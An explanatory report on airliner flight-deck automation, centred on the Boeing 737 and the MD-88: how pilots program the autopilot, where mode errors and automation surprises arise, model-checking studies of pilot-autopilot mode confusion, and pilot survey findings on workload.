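# Pilot programming and machine execution in flight-deck automation: where errors occur and what happens to workload

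## How pilots instruct the automation and how it flies the aircraft

Flight-deck automation is the equipment that steers an airliner and sets its engine power without a pilot's hands on the controls. Pilots set targets, such as an altitude, speed or heading, and select modes, which determine which target the automation follows and how. The automation then moves the control surfaces and thrust levers. Most airline flights use it from shortly after takeoff until shortly before landing.

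This division of labour between pilots and automation spread with the "glass cockpit" airliners of the 1980s, in which computer screens replaced many of the dials. Psychologists and accident investigators have since studied where errors occur, from instruction to execution, why crews sometimes lose track of what the automation is doing, and whether the arrangement reduces workload or moves it to other parts of the flight. The Boeing 737-300, a short-haul twin-jet of that period, is a good example because Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, drew much of their evidence from its pilots.

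### The equipment and the two pilots

The flight management system (FMS) is the computer that stores the route and performance data and can use them to steer the aircraft. Each pilot uses it through a control display unit (CDU), a keyboard with a small screen. The data are on separate pages, with one for takeoff, one that lists the route point by point, and others for climb, cruise and descent. Each screen shows one page at a time, so the pilots cannot see a value unless one of them has its page open.

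Pilots give short-term instructions through the mode control panel below the windscreen, which Airbus calls the flight control unit. It has knobs for speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, and buttons for the modes. Short labels on the main flight display, called mode annunciations, show which modes are active and which are armed, meaning they will take over once some condition is met. The button lights do not reliably show which modes are active. Andre's *Boeing 737 Systems Review* explains that the 737's altitude hold button goes dark while the aircraft is holding the altitude set on the panel, because the pilot cannot deselect the mode at that point.

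The autopilot moves the control surfaces and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. A pilot flying by hand usually still follows the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pitch and bank required by the selected modes. The modes therefore matter even when the autopilot is off.

An aircraft's speed and climb depend on each other because, at a fixed thrust, raising the nose trades speed for height. The autopilot and autothrottle therefore have to split control of the two, and the split differs between modes. The table shows it for the main vertical modes. The entries for level change and for VNAV, the mode in which the aircraft follows the vertical path stored in the FMS, come from the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, which covers a later version of the aircraft. Andre describes the same split in level change for the older versions.

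| Mode | What the autopilot holds with pitch | What the autothrottle does |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed (V/S) | The climb or descent rate set on the panel | Holds the selected speed, while it has thrust to do so |
| Altitude hold (ALT HOLD) | The altitude | Holds the selected speed |
| Level change (LVL CHG), climbing | The speed set on the panel | Holds the thrust limit |
| Level change, descending | The speed set on the panel | Goes to idle |
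| VNAV, climbing | The FMS target speed | Holds the FMS thrust limit |
| VNAV, cruising | The FMS altitude | Holds the FMS target speed |
| VNAV, descending on the stored path | The path | Goes to idle, and adds power if the aircraft gets too slow to stay on the path |

The autothrottle controls speed in three of these rows, and pitch controls it in the climbs and the level change descent. A pilot who has the wrong mode in mind will look to the wrong control when the speed drifts.

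The pilot flying is responsible for the path, whether flying by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the path and the other pilot's actions and makes the standard callouts. Under Boeing's *737-300/400/500 Flight Crew Training Manual* (1999), which uses the older name "pilot not flying" for the pilot monitoring, the pilot flying selects the modes when the autopilot is on. In manual flight the pilot monitoring selects them at the pilot flying's request, so that the pilot flying can concentrate on the path, and announces any change made without a request. Both pilots watch the annunciations. Before departure either pilot may type into the CDU, and the other must verify every entry that concerns the route or performance. In the air the pilot monitoring makes the entries and activates a change only after the pilot flying has confirmed it.

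### One flight, step by step

At the gate, the crew enter the parking position, route, weight, cruise altitude and cost index into the flight management system (FMS). The cost index is a number that expresses how much extra fuel the airline will burn to save time. From these entries the FMS computes economical climb and cruise speeds and an optimum altitude. All of these depend on weight, so entering too low a weight shifts several targets at once. The optimum altitude, for example, comes out too high.

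The crew also need three takeoff speeds: V1, the speed by which they must decide whether to stop; VR, at which the pilot raises the nose; and V2, the minimum safe speed after liftoff. They enter V1 and VR in the CDU, which marks them on the speed tape if the aircraft has one, and dial V2 into the mode control panel. Many airlines take off at less than full thrust to reduce engine wear. In one method, the crew enter an assumed temperature higher than the real one, which lowers the thrust setting. Most regulators allow a reduction of up to 25 per cent. Because the correct entry differs from the actual temperature, pilots lose the simplest way to spot a wrong entry.

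**Takeoff thrust.** On the runway, the pilot flying moves the thrust levers to about 40 per cent N1 (the rotation speed of the engine's fan, a common measure of thrust), lets the engines settle and presses the takeoff/go-around switch. The autothrottle then moves the levers to takeoff thrust. During the roll it switches automatically to throttle hold, a mode in which it cannot move the levers, so that a fault in the system cannot cut the power. The pilots can still move the levers by hand. Boeing cautions that with a headwind of 20 knots or more, throttle hold may engage before the autothrottle has made its last adjustments. Boeing makes the pilot monitoring responsible for checking that the thrust and mode are right and correcting the thrust if necessary.

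**Climb to a dialled altitude.** A controller clears the flight to 6,000 feet. With the flaps up and the autopilot on, the pilot flying sets 6,000 in the altitude window, selects a speed and presses the level change button. The annunciations change to MCP SPD for pitch (the autopilot is holding the speed set on the mode control panel) and N1 for the autothrottle (it is holding climb thrust). A thousand feet below the target, the pilot monitoring calls out the coming level-off. Near 6,000 feet, with no further input at the panel, the pitch annunciation changes to ALT ACQ (altitude acquire) as the autopilot levels the aircraft off, then to ALT HOLD, and the autothrottle switches to holding speed.

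The controller then clears the flight to 10,000 feet. The pilot dials in 10,000, but the aircraft stays at 6,000. Another person in the cockpit would have taken the number as a request to climb, but entering a new altitude only arms the vertical speed mode. The climb starts when the pilot turns the vertical speed wheel or selects another climb mode. Sarter and Woods saw pilots in a simulator enter new targets without activating a mode, then wonder why the aircraft did not respond.

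In VNAV, the FMS builds the descent path backwards from the lowest altitude restriction on the route up to the cruise altitude, assuming idle engines and using the winds the crew have entered. Boeing's rule of thumb is three nautical miles for each 1,000 feet, so a descent from 33,000 feet to 3,000 starts about 90 nautical miles before the aircraft reaches 3,000 feet. Before the descent point, a pilot must dial a lower altitude into the panel to arm the descent. At that point, the autothrottle brings the levers back to idle and the autopilot lowers the nose to follow the path. If a stretch of the path is too steep for the aircraft to hold its speed at idle, the pilot flying has to extend the speedbrakes, the panels on the wing that add drag.

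### Three causes of a mode change

Sarter and Woods trace mode changes to three sources: the pilot selects a mode, the aircraft reaches a target such as an altitude of 6,000 feet, or a protection limit takes effect to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. The last two are uncommanded mode changes, which the automation makes by its own rules without the pilot selecting the new mode at that moment.

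The reversion from vertical speed to level change shows how a protection limit works. Suppose a heavy aircraft is climbing and the pilot selects 2,500 feet per minute. The autopilot raises the nose to reach that rate, and the autothrottle adds thrust to keep the speed. If the engines reach their limit and cannot sustain both, the speed falls, because the autopilot in this mode holds only the rate of climb. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* gives the protection limit as a minimum speed of roughly 1.3 times the stalling speed. When the aircraft slows to that speed, the system reverts to level change, with a target speed 5 knots above the minimum. The autopilot now uses pitch to control speed, so the nose comes down, the speed recovers, and the system no longer holds the 2,500 feet per minute that the pilot selected.

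The 737-300 has the same reversion, which Sarter and Woods report occurs at excessive rates of descent as well as climb. The reversion is useful because without it the aircraft would approach a stall in the climb. But it also changes the vertical path sharply without any action by the crew, and the only explicit notice of the new mode is a changed label on a display.

Some mode changes do not fit neatly under one of the three causes. If a pilot selects a new altitude during the few seconds of altitude acquire, the 737 changes to vertical speed mode and keeps its current rate, even though the pilot only turned the altitude knob. If the new altitude is below a climbing aircraft, the aircraft keeps climbing until someone intervenes because, as Andre notes, vertical speed mode will fly away from the selected altitude as readily as towards it. LNAV, which follows the lateral route stored in the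 FMS, disconnects when it reaches the end of the route or a gap in it, which is neither a target reached nor a protection in the usual sense.

A pilot's selection does not always stay in effect. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes an approach on which the altitude capture mode engaged at about 3,400 feet, with 3,000 feet still set on the panel. The crew tried twice to select vertical speed to keep descending. Each time, the capture mode re-engaged one second later, and the aircraft levelled off at 3,000 feet, correctly capturing a target that the crew no longer wanted but had left in place.

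### Two sets of targets

The panel and the FMS each hold targets, and the active mode determines which ones the autopilot follows. In level change and vertical speed, it uses the panel's targets. In VNAV, the panel's speed window goes blank and the FMS supplies the speed, but both sources supply altitude targets. In a VNAV climb, the aircraft levels off at the panel altitude or the altitude stored in the FMS, whichever it reaches first. If the panel is set to 20,000 feet and the route has a 10,000-foot restriction, the aircraft levels off at 10,000. If the two values are swapped, it still levels off at 10,000, but because of the panel setting. On the 737 MAX, the annunciation is VNAV PTH when the stored altitude is the constraint and VNAV ALT when the panel altitude is.

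The same logic can keep an aircraft from descending at the top of descent. If the crew forget to dial in a lower altitude, the cruise altitude on the panel overrides the stored path. The aircraft stays level past the descent point, and its speed falls. Sarter and Woods received reports from pilots who were surprised by this because they did not realise that the panel target overrode the one in the CDU. They also found that pilots tended to think of the panel and the CDU as two separate systems, although the engineers had built them as one.

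Boeing advises pilots to set mandatory altitude restrictions on the panel even when the FMS already has them. This gives two safeguards against flying through a restriction, but it also means more dialling and more chances to leave an outdated altitude on the panel. Switching from VNAV to level change removes the FMS safeguard, because level change flies to the panel altitude and ignores restrictions stored along the route.

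### Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. It can happen only if the person has lost track of the mode and the same action has different results in different modes. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots enter a vertical speed and a descent angle through the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost alike. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent requires about 620 feet per minute. A pilot who wants that angle but enters the number in vertical-speed mode will descend about four times as fast as intended.

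Mode confusion occurs when the pilot is wrong about which mode is active or how it behaves. It is a state of mind and can last a long time without the pilot doing anything wrong, whereas a mode error is an act. Mode awareness, the opposite of mode confusion, means knowing the current mode and being able to predict what the automation will do next. An automation surprise is an event in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected, as in the missed top of descent.

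Researchers first developed the concept of mode error on simple devices such as word processors. These devices did nothing until the user pressed a key, so a mode error could appear only as a wrong action. Equipment that changes mode by itself also allows errors of omission, in which the pilot fails to act when needed. Sarter and Woods therefore consider the older concept inadequate and emphasize mode awareness instead.

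In its manual, Boeing usually attributes unexpected automation behaviour to the crew's incomplete understanding of the system, which points to training as the remedy. Sarter and Woods also found gaps in understanding, but they blame the design too, because the displays give weak feedback about what the automation is doing and there are so many modes. Their explanation points to redesign. Boeing partly concedes the design problem in the same manual, where it advises against normal use of the ARM autothrottle mode because its function can be confusing.

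### Where an error can enter

The flight above suggests five steps at which things can first depart from what was intended:

1. **Working out a value.** The crew or the ground staff get the weight, the speeds or the assumed temperature wrong, or a pilot mishears the altitude the controller has given.
2. **Entering it.** The value is right, but a pilot mistypes it, puts it in the wrong field or forgets to enter it.
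3. **Choosing the mode.** The target is right, but the pilot selects a mode that does not pursue it, selects none, or misjudges how the mode will behave.
4. **The machine's execution.** The instructions are right, but a failed sensor, a software fault or a broken component makes the machine do something else.
5. **Monitoring.** The crew fail to notice that the aircraft, or the situation around it, no longer fits the plan.

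This report uses this scheme to compare evidence, but other writers use different categories. Sarter and Woods, for example, grouped pilots' reports by themes such as VNAV, data entry and multiple methods for one task. Their data entry group consisted largely of inputs that the CDU rejected because the airline's aircraft ran three slightly different versions of the software. Few of those would count as entry errors under step 2, which covers wrong values that the system accepts. Totals from studies with different categories therefore cannot simply be added up.

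One event can also involve several steps. In the missed top of descent, the crew leave out an entry, the automation behaves as designed, and the crew may then be slow to notice that the aircraft is still level. The error is located at the entry, because that is where the flight first departed from the plan, although the crew could have caught it by monitoring. Monitoring is seldom the first step to go wrong, and far more often it determines how long an earlier error lasts.

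Uncommanded mode changes are hard to classify. When the 737 reverts to level change as designed and the crew do not expect it, the scheme puts the event under step 3, because the automation followed its rules and the crew's understanding of those rules was incomplete. Someone who thinks the rule itself is bad could reasonably put it under step 4.

### Workload

Workload is the demand a task places on a pilot's limited attention and time. Researchers either ask pilots to rate it, often on a NASA scale that scores mental and physical demand separately, or infer it from measurements. Physical work on the flight deck means holding the control column against the forces on it, trimming, and moving the thrust levers. Mental work means remembering clearances, planning the descent, choosing a mode, and checking that the aircraft is doing what it was told to do.

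Autopilot and autothrottle take over most of the physical work of flying, but their effect on mental work is harder to state. The pilot no longer has to correct every small deviation in height and speed and has more time to watch the flight as a whole. However, the pilot must also keep track of the automation. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways of changing altitude through the automation, each with its own behaviour. The pilot has to know them, pick one, and then follow its progress across annunciations, panel windows, the map and the CDU pages.

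The timing of programming work matters as much as the amount. Crews do much of it at the gate or in cruise, when they have time, but changes tend to come during the busier climb and descent. Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews in the 1980s, coined the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that reduces workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is high. Boeing tells crews that the FMS can reduce workload significantly if they prepare it properly before the flight and make changes in good time. It also warns that staying in VNAV may cause excessive workload when a controller imposes unplanned speed or altitude restrictions during the arrival, and advises crews to use level change or vertical speed instead.

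## What theory and formal models predict about error and workload

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, agreed that machines are extremely good at moment-to-moment control but doubted that automation would eliminate human error, because somebody still has to set up the equipment, watch it and decide whether to believe it. They were disputing a common argument for automating the cockpit, that a machine that takes over a task also removes the mistakes people make in doing it. The argument was appealing in 1980, when the industry attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error.

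Two of their cases show how errors can persist. In one, a crew in the southern hemisphere entered their starting position as a northern latitude in an inertial navigation system, which tracks position from the aircraft's own movements. Neither the system nor the crew caught the mistake before takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back because the crew could not reset the system in flight. The other was a fatal accident in 1979 involving a Nord 262, a small twin-propeller airliner. It had a device that turned a propeller's blades edge-on to the airflow if its engine lost power on takeoff, to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

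Wiener and Curry also distinguished automation of control from automation of monitoring. An autopilot takes over control and leaves the pilot to monitor it, while a warning system monitors the pilot. An aircraft can have much of one kind of automation and little of the other. Wiener and Curry associated the manual extreme with high workload and fatigue, and the automatic extreme with boredom, complacency and declining skill.

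Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also leaves the operator every task the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting. The 737's descent fits this description quite well, since the crew still have to dial in the lower altitude and work the speedbrakes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's wider point that the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the operator's contribution. A person without the skill to do the task would not know what to look for while monitoring it, and would be little use when they had to take over.

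### Clumsy automation and late surprises

Wiener's idea of clumsy automation concerns the timing of work. *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* presents his findings on the Boeing 757, including that workload "may be increased or decreased" and that crews have less time to look outside near airports.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes an escalation principle. When something goes wrong or the pace picks up, people have to monitor more, find more information and talk to each other more. Much of the work of operating the computer comes at the same time, because trouble forces a change of plan. A crew whose runway changes during the descent must reprogram the arrival while slowing down, extending the flaps and talking to the controller. In cruise, the same computer saves them from holding an altitude by hand, when they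 would have had attention to spare.

The same report extends the point from Sarter and Woods's earlier work that a machine that changes mode by itself also invites errors of omission. It argues that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without being instructed immediately beforehand, the pilot does not fully understand it, and its displays give weak feedback. Crews usually notice the problem from what the aircraft does, such as flying past the top of descent or through a target altitude, rather than from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover.

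Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four types in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000): acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each type can be automated to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. Their ten-level scale for decisions includes levels at which the computer suggests an option, acts if the person approves, acts unless the person vetoes it in time, or acts and then informs the person. They asked designers to judge each choice by its effect on workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and were wary of high levels of automation for decisions with dangerous consequences.

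Their scheme is useful here because the level of automation changes during one climb. When a pilot selects a climb mode, the pilot decides and the machine acts. When the autopilot reverts from vertical speed to level change, the machine decides, acts and then informs the pilot through a label. Wiener and Curry had already asked whether automatic equipment should make such a change and report it, or wait for the operator to acknowledge it first. But low-speed protection is of little use if it needs permission from a crew who have not noticed the speed.

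Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, sorted the new errors by the pilot's job. He described the pilot as a supervisor who plans, instructs the automation, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result, and he focused on errors in instructing, monitoring and intervening. Instruction errors include both poor plans and mistyped values. The five-step scheme above has no step for intervention, because intervention comes after the flight has departed from what the crew intended. It still affects the outcome, since a crew may see that something is wrong and not know which button will stop it.

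Olson reports that errors of commission, meaning wrong control actions, have decreased with automation, while errors of omission have increased. He says crews find errors late because data typed in at the gate may not affect the flight for many hours, and because pilots mainly check the indications they expect to change and miss unexpected changes. For example, some flight management computers delete the altitude restrictions along the route when the crew select a different runway, and pilots often fail to notice.

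### Three predictions

These arguments lead to three predictions that evidence could contradict:

1. Errors shift from handling the aircraft towards working out values, entering them and choosing modes.
2. Errors become rarer, but each one tends to be larger, and crews discover it later.
3. Workload falls in the quiet phases of a flight and rises in the busy ones.

A shift in where errors occur is hard to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews make 60 handling errors and 40 instruction errors over some number of flights, and that automation then removes 50 of the handling errors. Instruction errors rise from 40 to 80 per cent of the total, although crews make no more of them than before. A test therefore needs the number of errors per flight, on comparable flights, as well as each type's share of the total.

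Because of how the automation works, errors in programming it should be larger and caught later than errors in hand flying. A pilot flying by hand who drifts 100 feet high sees the altimeter move and corrects it. An autopilot with the wrong target holds it as steadily as it would hold the right one, so nothing in the aircraft's motion looks wrong. The prediction would be wrong if crews caught entry errors about as quickly as handling errors, or if the entry errors they missed were no more serious. Accident reports alone cannot settle this because investigators mostly see the errors that nobody caught.

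Testing the workload prediction requires measuring workload in each phase of flight, because the average over a whole flight could fall while the descent became harder. In a weaker version of the prediction, automation reduces workload in every phase, but least when the crew are busiest. That pattern would still be awkward for a designer, but it isn't what Wiener meant by clumsy automation, and an experiment should be able to distinguish the two.

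### The case that automation simply removes error and work

There is evidence for the optimistic view of automation. Billings (1991) reviewed the safety record for NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, when two-pilot, highly automated airliners had been in service for ten years. Accident rates in United States air transport had stayed level or declined over that time. He found no evidence that flying had become less safe and some evidence that it had become safer. Manufacturers had also removed work by using automation to certify complex airliners with two crew members instead of three, and navigation equipment had earlier replaced the navigator.

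Even Wiener, one of the pessimists, wrote that the equipment was highly reliable and worked as advertised. Some engineers in Wiener and Curry's time believed that pilots who intervened during approaches in poor visibility could only introduce error, and wanted the crew to monitor without intervening. On this view, automation should reduce errors at every step and workload in every phase, and any remaining problems should fade as training catches up.

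The ground proximity warning system is the optimists' best single example. It alerts pilots when the aircraft is getting dangerously close to terrain, and terrain collisions fell sharply after the United States required it in the mid-1970s. But the system automates monitoring, catching some of the pilots' errors while they still fly the aircraft. Its success is good evidence for giving crews better warnings, but little evidence about whether a machine that controls the flight path removes error.

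Overall accident rates also don't isolate the effect of automation, because they reflect changes in engines, radar, training and air traffic control as well. Olson notes that the rate had fallen sharply over 30 years but improved little in the most recent 15, despite continued advances in cockpit automation. Billings saw a contrary trend within the good record, with several accidents and a larger number of incidents arising from the interaction between crews and automation. Both observations are compatible with automation that removes many old errors and creates fewer new ones.

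According to Woods and Sarter, designers also replied that the system had "performed as designed" and the crew had behaved erratically. The strength of this reply depends on whether a reasonable pilot could have predicted what the system would do. That is partly a question of logic, and it has an answer for any particular autopilot.

### Writing the autopilot and the pilot as state machines

A state machine lists the conditions a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For example, if the pilot turns the vertical speed wheel while altitude hold is active, vertical speed becomes active. The format suits autopilots because, as Degani and Heymann say in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, logical statements make up more than 80 per cent of the code in modern automatic flight control systems.

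Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, modelled the software's outward behaviour and then searched the model for features that contribute to operators' mistakes. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, list six categories of such features from Leveson's group: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode transitions (called uncommanded mode changes in this report), lack of feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. The method needs no description of the pilot's mind, but the analyst finds only the kinds of problem already on the list.

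John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, added the pilot to the model in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002). He represents a pilot's plausible mental model of the autopilot as a second state machine, usually a simpler one, and runs it alongside the autopilot's. He also defines what it means for the two to agree. A program then tries the possible events in every order and stops if it reaches a state where they disagree. Engineers had long used this technique, known as model checking, on computer hardware and communication protocols.

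To study a level-off, the program needs to track only whether the aircraft is approaching the target altitude or has reached it, not its exact altitude or speed. This keeps the number of states small enough for the program to examine all of them, whereas a simulator trial covers only the few situations the crews encounter.

### The MD-88 altitude capture

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour flights in simulators of the DC-9 and its more automated descendant, the MD-88. One crew had levelled at 2,100 feet after abandoning an approach, and a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode.

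Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the button for the mode that holds airspeed with pitch. Three seconds later the autopilot changed to altitude capture, the mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. This change disarmed the altitude setting and removed the "ALT" label from the display. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode with nothing armed to stop the climb.

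The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed altitude hold and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet. The capture had in fact armed and then disarmed. He could hardly have reacted to the missing label before he turned the wheel, because no one can read a display and respond in a tenth of a second. After that he had only roughly 13 seconds to notice, the time the remaining 800 or 900 feet would have taken at the new rate.

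Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: the active pitch mode, which can be vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold, and whether the capture is armed. He gave the pilot one variable, whether to expect a level-off. In this mental model, arming the capture sets a limit on the climb, and the limit stays until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The two agree if the following holds in every state:

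*the pilot expects a level-off* = *the capture is armed* or *the active mode is altitude capture*

The program found this sequence, in which the two come to disagree:

| Event | Active pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a level-off? | Aircraft will level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
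| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

Selecting vertical speed has different results in the second and third rows. While the capture is armed, it changes only how the aircraft climbs to 5,000 feet, but a moment later it also removes that altitude limit. In the five-step scheme, the error was in choosing the mode, because the target was correct, the captain entered it correctly, and the autopilot followed its rules.

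The search took 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer. *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (Campos and Harrison, 2001) applied model checking to the same incident.

### Repairing the logic

Leveson and Palmer had already found the fault by examining their model by hand, and they proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft is in altitude hold. When Rushby added this repair to his model and ran the search again, he found a new disagreement between the autopilot and the modelled pilot. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the repaired autopilot cancelled the capture, but the pilot still expected it to apply when the climb resumed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their change might have other effects, but they did not report this one.

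Rushby then let altitude hold suspend the capture without cancelling it. The next search showed that if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel after the autopilot had begun to level off, the aircraft would continue levelling off. He made the button inactive during that phase, and the program checked all seven remaining states without finding a disagreement.

He also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose expectation could flip at any moment. With no display to consult, this pilot ran into many surprises. When the pilot had a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and checked it before every action, the pilot could again predict the result of each action. The remedy works only if pilots check the light every time, and a busy crew may not.

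Degani and Heymann focus on the display. In an example based on the autopilot they studied, an aircraft climbing to 9,000 feet begins its capture at 7,000 and, at 8,500, receives a clearance to descend. If the pilot dials in 8,000, the aircraft descends and captures that altitude, but if the pilot dials in 6,000, it keeps climbing indefinitely. The result depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the point where the capture began, which varies with the rate of climb and does not appear on any display. According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manuals nor the training mentioned this rule.

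Their paper quotes a pilot's report of the same behaviour. The crew were climbing through 26,500 feet to 27,000 when a controller cleared them down to 24,000. The first officer dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At that rate, they had been climbing for more than six minutes. Degani and Heymann conclude that more training could not have solved the problem, because a pilot who knew the rule would still lack the number needed to apply it. Their conclusion is a strong reply to designers who say the system performed as designed.

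### What such a proof establishes

Bredereke and Lankenau noticed that researchers had been looking for mode confusion without defining it precisely. They start from the rule that the user must not be surprised, and treat the mental model as a specification that the machine has to meet. A *trace* is a sequence of events that can occur. A *failure* is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform after it. If *M* is the machine and *P* the pilot's model of it, the rule requires

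traces(*M*) ⊆ traces(*P*) and failures(*M*) ⊆ failures(*P*).

The condition on traces means that the machine does nothing the pilot thinks impossible. The condition on failures means that it does not fail to do something the pilot thinks must happen, such as level off at 5,000 feet. The definition also allows for incomplete knowledge. A pilot who knows only that the capture will begin somewhere in the last couple of thousand feet is not confused, because the pilot's model permits any point in that range.

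In one of their small examples, a machine has four modes and the user's model of it has three. The model stops matching the machine after the second input, but the outputs still agree, so the user sees nothing odd until after the fourth. This is a simple logical version of the prediction that crews discover errors late. Even an attentive user would miss the error at first, because the machine's visible behaviour is the same for a while in two different modes.

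Given the two models, a search of this kind can prove that a confusion is possible and produce the steps that lead to it, but it cannot estimate how often those steps occur on real flights. For the MD-88, the frequency would depend on how often pilots turn the vertical speed wheel in the few seconds of capture, how many of them believe the altitude limit still applies, and how many notice the missing label in time. The models include none of these numbers, so the program treats rare and common sequences alike. Because Rushby deliberately leaves out much of the physics, the program can also produce physically impossible sequences, which the analyst has to discard.

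A clean result shows only that the two descriptions agree, and either could be wrong. Rushby states that he did not know whether his model matched the real MD-88 autopilot. The pilot's mental model is even harder to check, since nobody can observe it directly and it changes as the pilot learns and forgets. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 per cent, depending on the case. One plausible mental model may therefore describe most pilots in one situation and few in another. Rushby defends his approach by saying that he is looking for designs that invite error, not trying to describe any particular pilot. That seems right for finding faults, but it gives no basis for certifying that a design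 has none.

The method is even less useful for predicting workload. Rushby acknowledges that it does not cover a pilot who has trouble recalling the right model or has too many demands on his attention. As a rough measure, he suggests considering an autopilot too complex for reliable use if even the simplest mental model that can keep track of it needs many states. This might rank two designs by how much a pilot has to remember, but it would not show when in the flight remembering gets difficult, which is what the workload prediction is about. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the exhaustive search with a simulation that represents time, to use the strengths of each.

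Progress on modelling the pilot has since been slow. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes extracting an accurate mental model as a challenge, and notes that several formal studies of mode confusion represented the operator only through the inputs to the machine. More recent work tries to obtain models of the machine automatically. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) belongs to a line of research in which software infers a state machine from the observed behaviour of a cyber-physical system (CPS), a machine controlled by software, so that an analyst does not have to write the model by hand. It cites a 2025 paper by Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle on using learned models to adjust the level of automation. If these techniques work on a full autopilot, they would ease Rushby's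 worry about whether his model matched the aircraft, but an analyst would still have to find out separately what pilots believe the autopilot will do.

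## What pilots report in surveys

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported a three-year study of crews who flew the Boeing 757, an early glass-cockpit airliner, at two US airlines. Volunteers rated their agreement with 36 statements on a five-point scale. They were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, crew errors and their ability to manage the flight.

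In survey results that Sarter and Woods reproduce, about 55 per cent of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20 per cent agreed that there were modes and features of the FMS they did not understand.

Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of these statements to 757 and 767 pilots at another large American airline in autumn 1998. Pilots returned 575 of the 2,909 questionnaires, about 20 per cent. Their average rating was 3.37 for the statement that the automation still surprises them and 2.48 for the statement that they don't understand all its modes, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with 3 as neutral. The answers were close to those in Wiener's earlier study, although the median pilot had 2,570 hours on the aircraft, compared with 1,100 in Wiener's.

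Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and more comfort, but being comfortable with automation does not mean understanding it. Hutchins and colleagues used the label "magic" for a pattern of answers in which pilots agreed that automation kept them ahead of the aircraft, but also that it surprised them and that they misunderstood some modes. Sarter and Woods suggest that comfort could grow without understanding because pilots settle on a few methods that work and then have little reason to explore the rest.

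Two large surveys appeared in Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999). In one, Wiener and two colleagues followed Continental Airlines pilots moving to the 757. They questioned 150 volunteers on the first day of training, 102 of them three or four months after training ended, and 99 after about a year of flying. Morale was high and the pilots were less apprehensive than those in earlier studies, though they worried about losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look outside. About a third of the volunteers had dropped out by the second questionnaire, so the later answers may leave out some of the less contented pilots.

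The other survey, by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, received responses from 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region. They too were positive about automation but still encountered surprises. A large part of the questionnaire covered air traffic control, including late runway changes, speed changes and programming below 10,000 feet. In these situations, crews have to give the automation new instructions while already busy.

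### What pilots say about workload

Wiener's pilots split almost evenly on whether automation fails to reduce workload because there is more to monitor. Few were neutral. Answers in the 1998 survey leaned towards disagreement, with an average of 2.69, but pilots still fell into two camps, and the average describes neither well.

The same pilots agreed that automation freed them to manage the flight (3.79) and helped them stay ahead of the aircraft (3.51). But they leaned towards agreeing that they spent more time setting up and managing the automation than they would have spent flying by hand (3.17), and more of them agreed than in Wiener's study. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that the airlines' policies may differ, or that denser traffic may force more reprogramming in flight.

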